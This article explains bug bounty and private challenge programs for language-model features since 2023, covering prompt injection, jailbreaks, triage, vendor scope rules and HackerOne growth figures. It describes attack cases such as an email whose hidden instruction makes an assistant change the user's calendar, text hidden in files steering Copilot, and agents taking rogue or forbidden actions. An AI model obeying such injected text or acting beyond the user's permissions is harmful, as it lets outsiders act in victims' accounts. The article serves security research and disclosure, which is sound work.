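# Bug bounties and private HackerOne challenges for language-model features since 2023

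## How a bug bounty works when the target is a language model

A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of faults in an organisation's products, under published or private rules. Software companies ran such programs for websites and mobile apps well before chat assistants existed. Since 2023 a growing number of them, along with AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered bounties for faults in language models and the products built on them. Many use HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which supply reporting software, a pool of researchers and, for a fee, staff who check the reports.

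### The parts of a language-model feature

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A vendor turns it into a product feature by combining it with standing instructions (the system prompt), documents that the software fetches for each request (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), tools such as a browser or a mail client, and the permissions of the signed-in user. A model that can use tools and act is an agent.

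An email assistant might have instructions to summarise messages and manage appointments, access to the user's inbox, and the ability to edit the user's calendar with the user's own permissions. The instructions, the emails and the user's request all reach the model as text, and the model does not reliably distinguish the vendor's instructions from text in an email. How much this matters depends on what the vendor has connected to the model, so HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for customers, advises them to begin by listing every component: chat interfaces, programming interfaces, file uploads, the software that coordinates them, and any other service the model can access.

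### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the conversation. For example, a shoe shop might instruct its website's assistant to discuss only footwear, and a visitor might type a message that gets it to write a poem about the sea.

In the indirect form, the text arrives inside content that the model reads, such as a web page, a file or an email. Suppose a stranger sends our email user a message containing an instruction for the assistant to move tomorrow's lunch to three o'clock. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message and moves the lunch. The user typed nothing unusual and may never see the instruction.

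The poem harms nobody, but in moving the lunch, an outsider has acted inside someone else's account. Vendors drew this distinction early. Microsoft (2023) told researchers that being able to inject part of a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, and that whether it counts as one depends on what the injected prompt can cause. In its first rules for AI products, Google (2023) accepted injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or assets.

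A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests. A bounty program has to decide how many requests that set contains. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, an announcement from August 2024, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

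Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. One could call the shoe-shop poem a very mild jailbreak, since the shop's instructions were a kind of restriction. A jailbreak differs more clearly from an indirect injection, where the person at the keyboard is the victim rather than the attacker.

### Security faults and safety faults

Most programs sort reports into security faults and safety faults. A security fault gives someone data or powers they should not have, such as letting a stranger edit a user's calendar. In a safety fault, the model produces harmful content, even if nobody's account or data is affected.

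HackerOne also separates security from safety in its advice to customers, but its examples overlap. Its security list contains leaked system prompts, tampering with the documents a model retrieves, and hostile inputs that trigger unintended behavior. Its safety list contains biased or harmful output, invented facts, and ways of evading safeguards. A jailbreak fits both lists, as a hostile input and as a way of evading safeguards. OpenAI runs a *Safety Bug Bounty* alongside an older security program. The safety program accepts abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and staff may move a report from one program to the other. The categories still overlap, because the safety program also covers third-party prompt injection and data theft through agents.

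The distinction matters to researchers because a vendor may pay for one kind of fault and not the other. Vendors still disagree over whether bounties should cover jailbreaks.

### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher discovers the calendar fault. She starts with the program's policy, which sets the scope, the products and kinds of fault the program accepts reports about. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last revised on July 27, 2026, a program's policy may override the platform's general guidelines where they conflict. Many policies also include a safe harbor, the vendor's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing that follows its rules.

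A researcher reproduces the fault between two accounts of her own and submits a report. HackerOne asks for a detailed description with clear steps or a working demonstration, and no personal data about third parties. Reports about a model need further details. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts, including developers. The developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, since one model family may reach users through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, compared with 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

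The next step is triage, the first review, which determines whether the report is valid, new and in scope, and how severe the fault is. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes the procedure for customers who pay for the service. An automated system examines the report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It can forward the report to the validation team, ask the researcher for more information or, if its confidence is high enough, close the report; otherwise a human analyst takes over the intake. An analyst who finds the report valid writes a summary with steps to reproduce the fault, then proposes a severity using CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard) and an award from the program's price table. Bugcrowd's process is similar. According to its *Managed Triage Guide* (2023), staff check the scope, look for duplicates and replicate the finding before they confirm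 its rating. Bugcrowd's *Submission Overview* lists the ratings, which run from P1, the most critical, to P5.

The report then goes to the vendor, whose own engineers may repeat much of the work. *HackerOne Process*, an internal handbook at the software company GitLab, tells staff to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation, calculate a CVSS score, and open an internal ticket with a due date. Reports are ranked because engineers' time is limited. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, points out that a development team probably cannot address every legitimate report when it arrives.

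A closed report on HackerOne ends in one of five states, and the state changes the researcher's standing on the platform, as HackerOne's *Report States* lays out:

| Closed state | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The fault no longer occurs and needs no further action | +7 |
| Informative | The information is sound but requires no action, often because the vendor accepts the risk | None |
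| Duplicate | Someone reported the fault earlier, or the vendor already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

Bugcrowd's report labels differ from HackerOne's, which matters when comparing the two platforms' counts of valid reports. Bugcrowd's *Understanding Substates* lists a separate rejection label for faults that staff could not reproduce. It classes "informational" reports as both valid and rejected, but Bugcrowd's overview of submissions lists them under accepted reports.

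If the vendor accepts the calendar report, it decides what to pay. HackerOne's sample price table for customers lists an injection that makes an assistant change settings on another user's behalf as High, worth $5,000, and using the assistant to take over another user's account as Critical, worth $7,000. These prices are suggestions, and HackerOne's standards let the vendor decide whether to pay and how much. Bugcrowd likewise shows customers a market rate that they can adjust. On Bugcrowd, the reward follows the customer's approval of the report, so the researcher can be paid before the fault is fixed.

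The vendor might fix the calendar fault by making the assistant ask the user to confirm each change. The researcher can then retest, and if the fault is gone, the vendor marks the report resolved. If she later finds a way around the fix, HackerOne requires a new report that refers to the old one.

The last step is public disclosure, which doesn't always happen. Under the default setting in HackerOne's standards, either side may ask to publish a closed report, and a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if nobody objects. Other settings require the vendor's consent or prohibit publication.

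### Types of program

A vendor's cheapest option is a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports without promising payment. Rami, a solutions architect at Bugcrowd, calls it a "see something, say something" model and recommends it to organisations new to working with outside researchers.

A bounty program adds payment, and it may be public or private. Any researcher on the platform can report to a public program, while a private one is open only to researchers whom the vendor has invited or accepted, and its rules are usually not public. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every program on the platform begins as private and may stay so indefinitely. HackerOne warns that the number of reports can rise five- to tenfold when a program becomes public, and it recommends that a customer first invite more than 100 researchers and receive ten reports. It gives no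 data to support that multiple, but the number of reports almost certainly does rise. Private programs also limit what outsiders can learn, because HackerOne places participants under strict non-disclosure by default and advises researchers who intend to publish not to join. Anthropic's August 2024 program was private, and invited researchers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a safeguard system that the company had not yet released.

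A challenge is a time-limited contest with a fixed target, a fixed goal and a prize. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to apply to take part, the only target was the ChatGPT agent, and the goal was to find a single jailbreaking prompt that would get it to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. HackerOne's *Product Offerings* uses "challenge" more loosely, for any private security test with a time limit, such as one before a product release. Bugcrowd's closest equivalent is what Rami calls an on-demand bounty, which lasts two or four weeks and draws on a fixed pool of rewards.

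In a paid red-team engagement, the customer buys a project. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes about a week of scoping, a workshop where the customer names the outcomes it most fears, selection of suitable researchers, 15 or 30 days of testing against agreed objectives, and a final report. HackerOne still recommends a price per finding, so the researchers' incentives resemble those of a bounty. Unlike a bounty, the project has an agreed plan and a report that covers the threats considered as well as the failures found. Bugcrowd's penetration tests, the older equivalent for ordinary software, pay testers for their effort.

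The platforms recruit researchers, match them to targets and filter reports. HackerOne can either manage a bounty from end to end or host one that the vendor manages. In both cases, the vendor makes the decisions about scope, final severity, reward and repair.

### Where models strain the system

Every step from submission to payment relies on someone else being able to reproduce the fault, but the same input to the same language model may give different results. Google's late-2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, reports that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough for staff to reproduce a fault. Closely related models answer differently, and a change in tuning can make a fault vanish and later return. The staff could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the fault appeared only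 once in a hundred tries. At that rate, if the tries are independent, a reviewer has about an 18% chance of seeing the fault in 20 attempts and needs roughly 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Faults in agents are even harder to reproduce because, as OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* notes, agents work in many steps, each of which can vary, and carry information over from earlier ones. A researcher who reports a real but intermittent fault therefore risks rejection and, on HackerOne, possibly a loss of reputation.

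It is also harder to establish that the behavior was wrong. HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a bug that lets an attacker act "in violation of an expressed security policy". Vendors configure much of a model's behavior in ordinary language, which Google found blurs what counts as a valid bug. Longpre and colleagues use a wider term, "flaw", which also covers violations of an implicit policy. That suits research into AI failures, but a bounty needs rules that both sides can read beforehand. HackerOne suggests writing them as plain prohibitions, such as that the assistant should not reach other users' data or make account changes for the current user. The ban on account changes would stop our email assistant from doing its ordinary work. The vendor would have to prohibit only changes that the user did not ask for, and someone would then have to judge what the user had asked for.

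Faults in a language model are also harder to repair than faults in conventional software, where an engineer can often correct the code and test the correction. Bugcrowd lists changed prompts, access rules, retrieval logic and retraining as possible remedies for AI faults, and HackerOne tells red-team customers that many safety faults need something like retraining instead of a simple code fix. A vendor may also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Retraining and filtering make a failure less likely, but a rephrased request may still get through, so "resolved" is a weaker claim for a model than for a login page. Google has acknowledged that the number of possible jailbreaks for a model may be infinite.

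Security faults often escape this last problem. A confirmation step in the calendar protects the user even when the model is easily fooled, as long as the user reads the confirmation message, whereas the only comparable check on a harmful answer is another imperfect filter. This may partly explain why, according to Google, about one in six of its first year's AI reports led product teams to make a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty program. Jailbreaks were out of scope that year, so the comparison leaves out the faults that are hardest to define and repair.

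## How many programs have opened to AI since 2023

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 1,121 customer programs with some connection to AI in the year to June 2025. That is well over half of the programs on the platform, but it isn't the number that had opened to AI, because a program could be counted without changing its rules. HackerOne's later growth figures are hard to reconcile with this count. Launches at the large vendors are better documented.

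### Launches at four large vendors

| Date | Vendor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2023 | OpenAI | Opens a public security bounty on Bugcrowd |
| October 2023 | Microsoft | Opens a bounty for AI products |
| October 2023 | Google | Extends its existing bounty program to AI products |
| August 8, 2024 | Anthropic | Expands its private model-safety program on HackerOne to safeguards not yet released |
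| 2025 | Anthropic | Runs a similar program for a newer version of those safeguards |
| October 2025 | Google | Gives AI products a bounty program of their own |
| March 25, 2026 | OpenAI | Opens the public Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd |
| May 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Moves security reports from an unpaid disclosure program to a public bounty on HackerOne |

OpenAI (2023) launched its bug bounty program with rewards of $200 to $20,000, depending on severity. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023). That pace later slowed, and Infosecurity Magazine puts the total at 409 rewarded vulnerabilities by March 2026, or about 12 a month.

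OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty covered its software but not the behavior of its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program". OpenAI later paid for some jailbreaks through private campaigns, including the ChatGPT agent challenge of 2025 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, another on biological risks in GPT-5. In March 2026 it opened a public program for abuse and safety risks, which still rejects jailbreaks that yield only rude language or easily found information (OpenAI, 2026).

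The program Anthropic announced in August 2024 expanded an older private one. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported at the time that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who find safety flaws in chatbot outputs. But Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had already been running an invitation-only program with HackerOne, which rewarded researchers for finding safety issues in its released models. The Axios claim could therefore be true only of public programs.

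A timeline built from announcements will tend to date programs later than they opened, and it will miss any private program the vendor never announces. There could be many of these on HackerOne, where programs start out private.

It is also unclear what to count as one program. In 2025 Anthropic announced a bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, targeting an updated, unreleased version of Constitutional Classifiers, its system of safeguard classifiers. Anthropic's help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing HackerOne program that covers universal jailbreaks in deployed systems and occasionally includes targeted programs. One could count these as several programs or as one that has changed its target.

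In May 2026, Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure program to new reports and sent researchers to its bounty program on the same platform (Anthropic, 2026). Reports already in the old program stayed there for triage. Because the bounty program took over new reports, the number of places to report a security fault did not rise. The difference for researchers is that the published bounty rules offer money for reports with enough detail to reproduce the fault.

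Other bounties have closed or shrunk. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, lists three cases from 2026. The maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its HackerOne bounty in January because of a flood of AI-written reports. Intel stopped paying cash rewards on Intigriti, another bounty platform, in September. In early October, Google paused reports to its program for open-source software, citing a rise in automated reports, most of them invalid. HackerOne also paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. None of these programs was for AI features, so they don't reduce the number in the table. AI products have thus been gaining bounties while some ordinary software has been losing them, partly because AI has made reports so much easier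 to write.

### HackerOne's counts

HackerOne's statistics cover far more vendors than these four. HackerOne counts a report as an "AI vulnerability report" if it is about a fault in an AI system, whether or not the researcher used AI to find it.

The earliest figures, from an article by the trade site SecurityInformed, cover activity across HackerOne's AI work but don't include the number of programs that had opened. Between January 2023 and early 2024, more than 200 researchers submitted over 1,200 safety and security reports about AI deployments and received more than $230,000. That is roughly six reports per researcher and $190 per report. HackerOne was selling AI testing in several forms at the time, including penetration tests, security assessments and bounties. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, hired researchers for a contest to make an image generator produce specific kinds of content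 that worried the company.

From then on, HackerOne's annual reports mostly give growth rates. The table shows the period that each edition covers.

| Data from | Programs or assets | Valid AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to August 2024 | AI assets in scope up 171% | |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 1,121 programs, up 270% in a year | Up 210% in a year |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Programs with AI assets in scope doubled in two years | Up 222% in two years |

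Rowe's *AI safety issues high in hacker report* gives the 171% figure, and HackerOne (2024) gives the period for that edition. An asset is a single item in a program's scope, such as a website or an app, so one customer with ten chatbots could add ten assets but only one program. The 171% therefore can't be used to check the later figures for programs.

The 2025 edition has the most detail. Valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in a year, and reports of AI systems disclosing sensitive information rose 152%. HackerOne classed 65% of the growth in AI reports as security issues and 35% as safety issues. Of the ten categories of AI fault in its chart, six grew by less than the overall 210% and one shrank by 5%. A few categories must therefore account for most of the increase, and prompt injection is probably the largest.

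More researchers were also working on AI. In HackerOne's survey of 1,825 researchers, the share who focus on AI systems rose from 9% to 19% in a year. Some of the growth in reports presumably came from the additional researchers, rather than from more programs or worse products.

### What the 1,121 programs have in common

Sources differ on what the figure of 1,121 counts. The report defines it as programs "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report", and Williams uses nearly the same words in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, a post on HackerOne's blog. HackerOne's press release (2025) omits valid AI reports and describes all 1,121 as programs that included AI in their scope. Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, calls them 1,121 new AI assets and gives the increase as 73% rather than 270%.

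The second half of the definition makes a large difference to HackerOne's count. Suppose a shop's bounty program covers everything on its website, and the shop adds a chat assistant to the site. A researcher reports that the assistant will reveal another customer's order, and the shop accepts the report. HackerOne's count now includes the shop's program, although nobody at the shop has edited the rules or decided to invite AI research.

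The count may also include programs that pay nothing. HackerOne drew its data from all customer programs active in the period, and the Anthropic link in its list of key technology programs leads to a disclosure program that Anthropic has since closed. For a researcher looking for paid AI work, 1,121 is best read as an upper limit for HackerOne in that year, and each program's policy still needs checking.

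The 73% in Knowles's article and the 270% rise probably describe the same increase. A rise of 270% means that the number became 3.7 times as large, so the previous year's count was about 303 programs and the increase was about 818. That is 73% of the new total, 1,121, so somebody probably divided the increase by the new total instead of the old one. If so, "assets" is a slip for "programs".

### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures

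The 2026 figure for programs comes from Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive. She said in a Help Net Security interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, that the number of programs with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years. If she was counting the same thing as the 2025 report, the number rose from 303 in 2024 to 1,121 in 2025, then fell to about 606 in 2026. Nearly half the programs would have dropped AI within a year, which is hard to believe when there were still more AI reports coming in than in 2024.

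A change in definition is more likely. Sprague spoke only of programs with AI assets in scope, which would leave out any program that had qualified in 2025 just by receiving a valid AI report. At most 303 programs had AI in scope in 2024, so a doubling gives at most about 606 in 2026. If the number did not fall between 2025 and 2026, no more than 606 of the 1,121 programs had AI in scope in 2025, and more than 500 were counted only because they had received a valid AI report. This rough estimate assumes that HackerOne used the same definition for both years of its 270% comparison and did not revise the 2024 figure later, but it fits the published numbers much better than the press release does.

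The figures for reports need a similar check. HackerOne (2026) says valid AI reports grew 222% over two years, but it had already given growth of 210% for the first of those years alone. Taken at face value, these figures put the number of reports at 3.10 times its 2024 level in 2025 and 3.22 times that level in 2026, which is growth of about 4% in the second year. Valid reports of every kind rose by about 9% over the same year, from 84,900 to 92,194. If so, AI reports had been the fastest-growing part of the platform, but their share of all valid reports fell slightly in the second year.

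The two figures do not seem to be comparable. HackerOne's 2026 summary highlights increases of 557% for leaked system prompts, 455% for misinformation and 264% for improper handling of a model's output. The first two are not among the ten categories in the 2025 report, so HackerOne seems to have sorted its reports under a different list. It may have reclassified older reports at the same time. If that raised the 2024 total, the two-year growth rate would be lower even if the second year was busy.

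Prompt injection is oddly missing from those highlights. Reports of it rose 540% in the first year. Even if they had then stayed level, the two-year rise would be 540%, larger than two of the three increases HackerOne featured. The number of reports may have fallen, or HackerOne may have moved some of them into the category for leaked system prompts or preferred to feature newer topics.

HackerOne's summary uses two-year comparisons for several other measures, including the backlog of unfixed faults and the time taken to fix critical ones, so the switch from one-year to two-year growth was not specific to AI. The switch could still hide a slowdown in AI reports, but the published percentages are not enough to tell.

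### Growth rates without totals

HackerOne gives growth rates for AI reports without the number of reports, so a rise of 540% could mean going from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. By contrast, Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform, gave Kommersant its totals for accepted reports of all kinds, which rose from 3,200 in the first nine months of 2025 to 4,700 in the same months of 2026. Readers can therefore check the 48% increase it claims and see how many reports it represents.

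We can roughly estimate the number of AI reports on HackerOne from the $2.1 million in AI bounties that Knowles reports for 2025. At the platform's average bounty of $1,090, that would pay for about 1,900 reports, which is around 2% of all valid reports that year and fewer than two for each of the 1,121 programs. If the average AI bounty were only $500, the total would be about 4,200. Either way, AI was a small part of the platform's work, and many of the programs counted can have received no more than two AI reports.

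HackerOne also has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells AI testing. Its 2026 summary page links to its AI red-teaming service directly beneath the 222% figure. A company in that position will tend to publish the comparisons that make demand look strongest, though this is no reason to think the number is false. There are also small inconsistencies. For example, the share of surveyed researchers using AI or automation tools is 67% in the 2025 report but 70% in the press release.

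Synack (2026), a competing seller of security testing, also reports an increase. It says that AI and language-model testing missions on its platform grew by 120% in 2025, while the total number of vulnerabilities it found stayed fairly stable. It doesn't say how many missions there were either. Because both companies have the same incentive, their figures together are weaker evidence than one independent count would be. Still, it would be surprising if both were wrong about the increase, given how many companies have added AI features since 2023.

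A better count would start from the programs' rules. Researchers have surveyed the policies of 264 vendors this way, which avoids counting a program as open to AI just because someone once reported an AI flaw to it. HackerOne could do the same for its customers by publishing, for each June since 2023, how many programs list an AI asset in scope and how many of those pay.

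## Deciding which AI faults qualify for a reward

If a bug bounty program includes a chat assistant, its rules need to specify which products are covered, which kinds of fault qualify for a reward, what harm a report must demonstrate, and where researchers should send everything else. If the rules said only that the assistant was in scope, the company would owe a reply, and arguably a payment, to everyone who reported getting it to swear.

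Google, OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft pay when an outsider can use an AI product to reach another person's data or act in another person's account. They rarely pay when the model has only produced text it shouldn't. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, instead runs a program that buys reports about other companies' models, and it accepts jailbreaks.

### Choosing the products

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both sell assistants called Copilot, so the product's name doesn't always show which bounty program should receive a report. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, provided that the researcher tests from a personal account. Microsoft has a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work. GitHub, whose Copilot helps programmers write code,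 covers the Copilot features on its own website, a command-line version and a coding agent. It sends faults in the chat extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, to Microsoft, which maintains that extension. Microsoft sends faults in the underlying OpenAI model to OpenAI. A researcher who finds that "Copilot" obeys instructions hidden in a file may have to work out which component failed before choosing among four programs.

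Google's bounty program covers most of its AI products and sorts them into three tiers that affect the size of the reward. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications as flagship products. AI Studio, the Jules coding agent and the less central Workspace applications are standard products. The third tier covers other AI integrations, with some exceptions.

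New features need their own rule because AI products change quickly. GitHub accepts new features as soon as they appear on its Copilot site and excludes prototypes that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for new features, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Microsoft lists its products by name, which is clearer but takes more upkeep. It revised its Copilot rules 15 times between the launch in October 2023 and April 2026. Some revisions only tidied links, but others added products, dropped Bing's generative search or removed a type of fault from the award table. Researchers should therefore read the rules when they start testing, and probably again when they submit.

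### The harm a report must show

A bug bounty's scope can list attack techniques or the results of attacks. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* sorted AI faults mostly by technique: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation of a model, inputs altered to cause a wrong classification, and theft of a model. Google had to separate harmful cases from harmless ones within each category. Recovering training data qualified if the data was sensitive and not public. A hidden trigger planted in a model qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

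Google's program, opened in October 2025, has eight categories, most of which describe the result of an attack. The top category is the rogue action, which Google defines by its effect on "the state of the victim’s account or data with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. An email that makes an assistant move a lunch in the user's calendar changes the victim's data, but Google might doubt that the change has a clear security impact. An email that made the assistant delete the whole calendar would more clearly qualify.

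The other categories, as SecurityWeek describes them, cover:

- leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval
- theft of a model's parameters
- lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment
- other theft of data
- unauthorised use of server-side features
- persistent denial of service
- web code that an attacker injects into a Google-branded page, where it stays and other users see it, if it would make a convincing phishing attack.

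Press accounts of Google's program seem to disagree about whether it covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend). TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. The most likely explanation is that Google won't pay for an injection alone, such as a user typing an instruction that changes the answer in her own session, but will pay for a rogue action or data leak that an injection causes. The March 2025 rules made the same distinction.

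Microsoft still lists prompt injection as a named type of fault and grades it by its consequences. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is rated Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click something. An injection with no security impact on anyone except the attacker normally earns no reward.

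GitHub is the most explicit about which faults it already knows of. It says it knows that text in a file, a comment or an issue (a ticket describing work to be done) can steer Copilot's output, even when people cannot see the text, and it does not reward further demonstrations of this. A prompt injection qualifies only if it gives the attacker extra privileges, exposes data from another customer or repository, or causes an action without the confirmation that GitHub requires.

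A programmer assigns an issue to GitHub's coding agent, which works in an environment limited to one repository and then proposes changes for a person to review. If an outsider words an issue so that the agent rewrites the wrong page, GitHub regards that as expected behavior. A valid report would show the agent reaching a secret, a repository or a network resource outside its environment, or its changes landing on a protected branch without the required review.

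GitHub applies the same test to its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The server acts with the user's credentials, and a report that it returned data beyond the user's permissions qualifies. A report that the model's software ignored a tool's read-only label does not qualify, because the label is only advice to that software.

Rules like these give engineers a specific flaw to fix, such as a missing permission check. They also rely heavily on the person who approves the agent's work. If hidden text leads Copilot to suggest a harmful change and the user accepts it, GitHub treats the outcome as the user's decision. That is fair when the change is three lines long and easy to understand, but less fair when it is 2,000 lines long. A researcher who found a reliable way to hide a harmful change inside a plausible one would probably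 earn nothing, even though the method would be useful to attackers.

Microsoft also reserves the right to reject reports of fault patterns for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Researchers usually can't tell which patterns those are, so they can follow the published rules and still receive no reward.

The harm in a leaked system prompt is often doubtful, even though HackerOne classes such leaks as security faults. Microsoft does not consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, although it rates a fault that reveals another user's confidential input as Important. Google's March 2025 rules accepted a leaked prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Microsoft and Google have the better argument, because a vendor should assume that a determined user can read the system prompt. If the prompt contains a password, the mistake was putting the password there.

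### OpenAI's division between security and safety

OpenAI runs two public programs, so researchers have to decide which one a fault belongs to. Under the November 2025 rules, its security program excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have a further, directly verifiable security impact. This rules out jailbreaks and cases where the model only appears to run code or reveal secrets. Running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated environment built for that purpose, is a product feature. A researcher who reports an escape from the sandbox must include system output that can distinguish it from code running normally inside.

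OpenAI's safety program accepts reports of several kinds of fault that would not fit well under those rules. These include outside text that hijacks a victim's agent, and agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Other harmful actions by an agent count if the harm is plausible and material. The program also covers exposed proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning, and methods of bypassing account controls, such as evading a ban.

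Faults that let users reach features or data beyond their permissions go back to the security program. Other vendors handle these faults differently. Google has a category for unauthorised use of server-side features. GitHub treats Copilot usage beyond what a user paid for as a billing matter, unless the user is using up another organisation's allowance or can see another customer's data.

OpenAI may pay, case by case, for a flaw it has not listed if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher can show that a flaw is dangerous and still earn nothing if OpenAI's engineers would not know what to change, so a report under this clause should propose a fix.

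### Where excluded reports should go

A company that excludes harmful output from its bounty still needs to hear about it. Google directs these reports to the feedback tools inside its products, and they should include the model, the context and other metadata. Written bounty reports often lack these details, so the feedback button may be the better channel regardless of payment. OpenAI has a separate form for model behavior. GitHub takes reports of unsafe patterns in suggested code by email and directs reports of billing abuse to customer support.

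Microsoft accepts content reports through the same portal as security reports and asks researchers to mark them as "AI derived harm". It classifies them only as in or out of scope for investigation and doesn't assign a severity. The Copilot bounty requires a severity of at least Moderate, so a content report can't earn a reward there, though Microsoft says reports outside one program may still qualify under its standard award policy. The portal does not take reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through the reporting tools in the product or a dedicated form.

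It makes sense to set up these channels before opening the bounty, because people will otherwise send every report to the bounty program. Some may do so even if the rules clearly exclude an issue. In OpenAI's security rules, the warning "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." appears both above and below the section on model behavior, which suggests that many people had missed it.

### Paying for faults in other companies' models

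Mozilla opened its program, the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), in June 2024. Under terms last updated in October 2026, 0DIN buys reports about widely used models and applications made by companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, including open-source models. A model fault must lie in the model itself, for example a jailbreak or a way to extract its weights. An application fault must start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, which may be reading data, changing it or running code.

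0DIN can't repair any of these products. Once it has agreed a contract with the researcher, it tries to give the vendor an overview, and the vendor may ask for the full report. According to its *AI Bug Bounty* page, 0DIN also turns validated reports into test probes, findings for customers or signals for evaluating models, and it advertises a scanner and a data feed built on them. A jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix can therefore still be useful, for example to a bank that wants to know whether its own filters would catch it.

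In March 2026, 0DIN widened its scope to include faults in 29 agent products, such as coding assistants and browsers (Eddings, 2026, *0DIN Expands*). An attack on an agent qualifies only if it involves private data and does not require telling the victim to paste a prompt into the agent. 0DIN also narrowed its scope for jailbreaks by requiring researchers to show that a method works in at least two of the content categories it tests, for example weapons of mass destruction and copyright violation. Eddings argues that a method confined to one category probably exploits a small gap in the model's tuning that the vendor can close, while one that works in several categories points to a deeper weakness.

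The formula that 0DIN uses to score jailbreaks also favours breadth:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the proportion of vendors affected, M the proportion of models affected, R how well the method adapts to other categories, and F the quality and usefulness of the forbidden output. A method that affects a tenth of vendors and a tenth of models, with full marks for R and F, scores 6.4 out of 10, compared with 10 if it worked everywhere. OpenAI would have little reason to pay more for a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, but 0DIN's customers may use both companies' models.

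0DIN's *Program Scope* makes exceptions for individual models. It rejects jailbreaks about illicit drugs for every Anthropic model it lists, and for some other companies' models it also rejects copyright violations. Because such a list is hard to apply to a new finding, 0DIN recommends that researchers first send a short abstract naming the affected models. It promises to say within three business days whether the fault is in scope and what it might be worth. Other programs could usefully copy this, since reading an abstract takes the vendor little time and can save the researcher days of writing.

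### The dispute over paying for jailbreaks

In its late-2024 review, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first is that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. For example, a user who persuades a shop's AI assistant to write a rude limerick about the manager harms no one else.

Duplicate reports are also hard to identify. Google pays the first person to report a fault, so it has to know when two reports describe the same one. If two researchers make the same forbidden request inside two different stories, they may have found one jailbreak or two. Paying both would encourage people to keep submitting variations, but the second researcher would seem unfairly treated if only the first were paid.

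The third reason is that the number of jailbreaks may be infinite. A vendor that buys a report of an ordinary bug and fixes it has one fewer bug to buy, but researchers can keep producing new jailbreaks as long as the price is worth their time. OpenAI makes a related argument in its security rules, which say that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be directly fixed, and that they often need substantial research.

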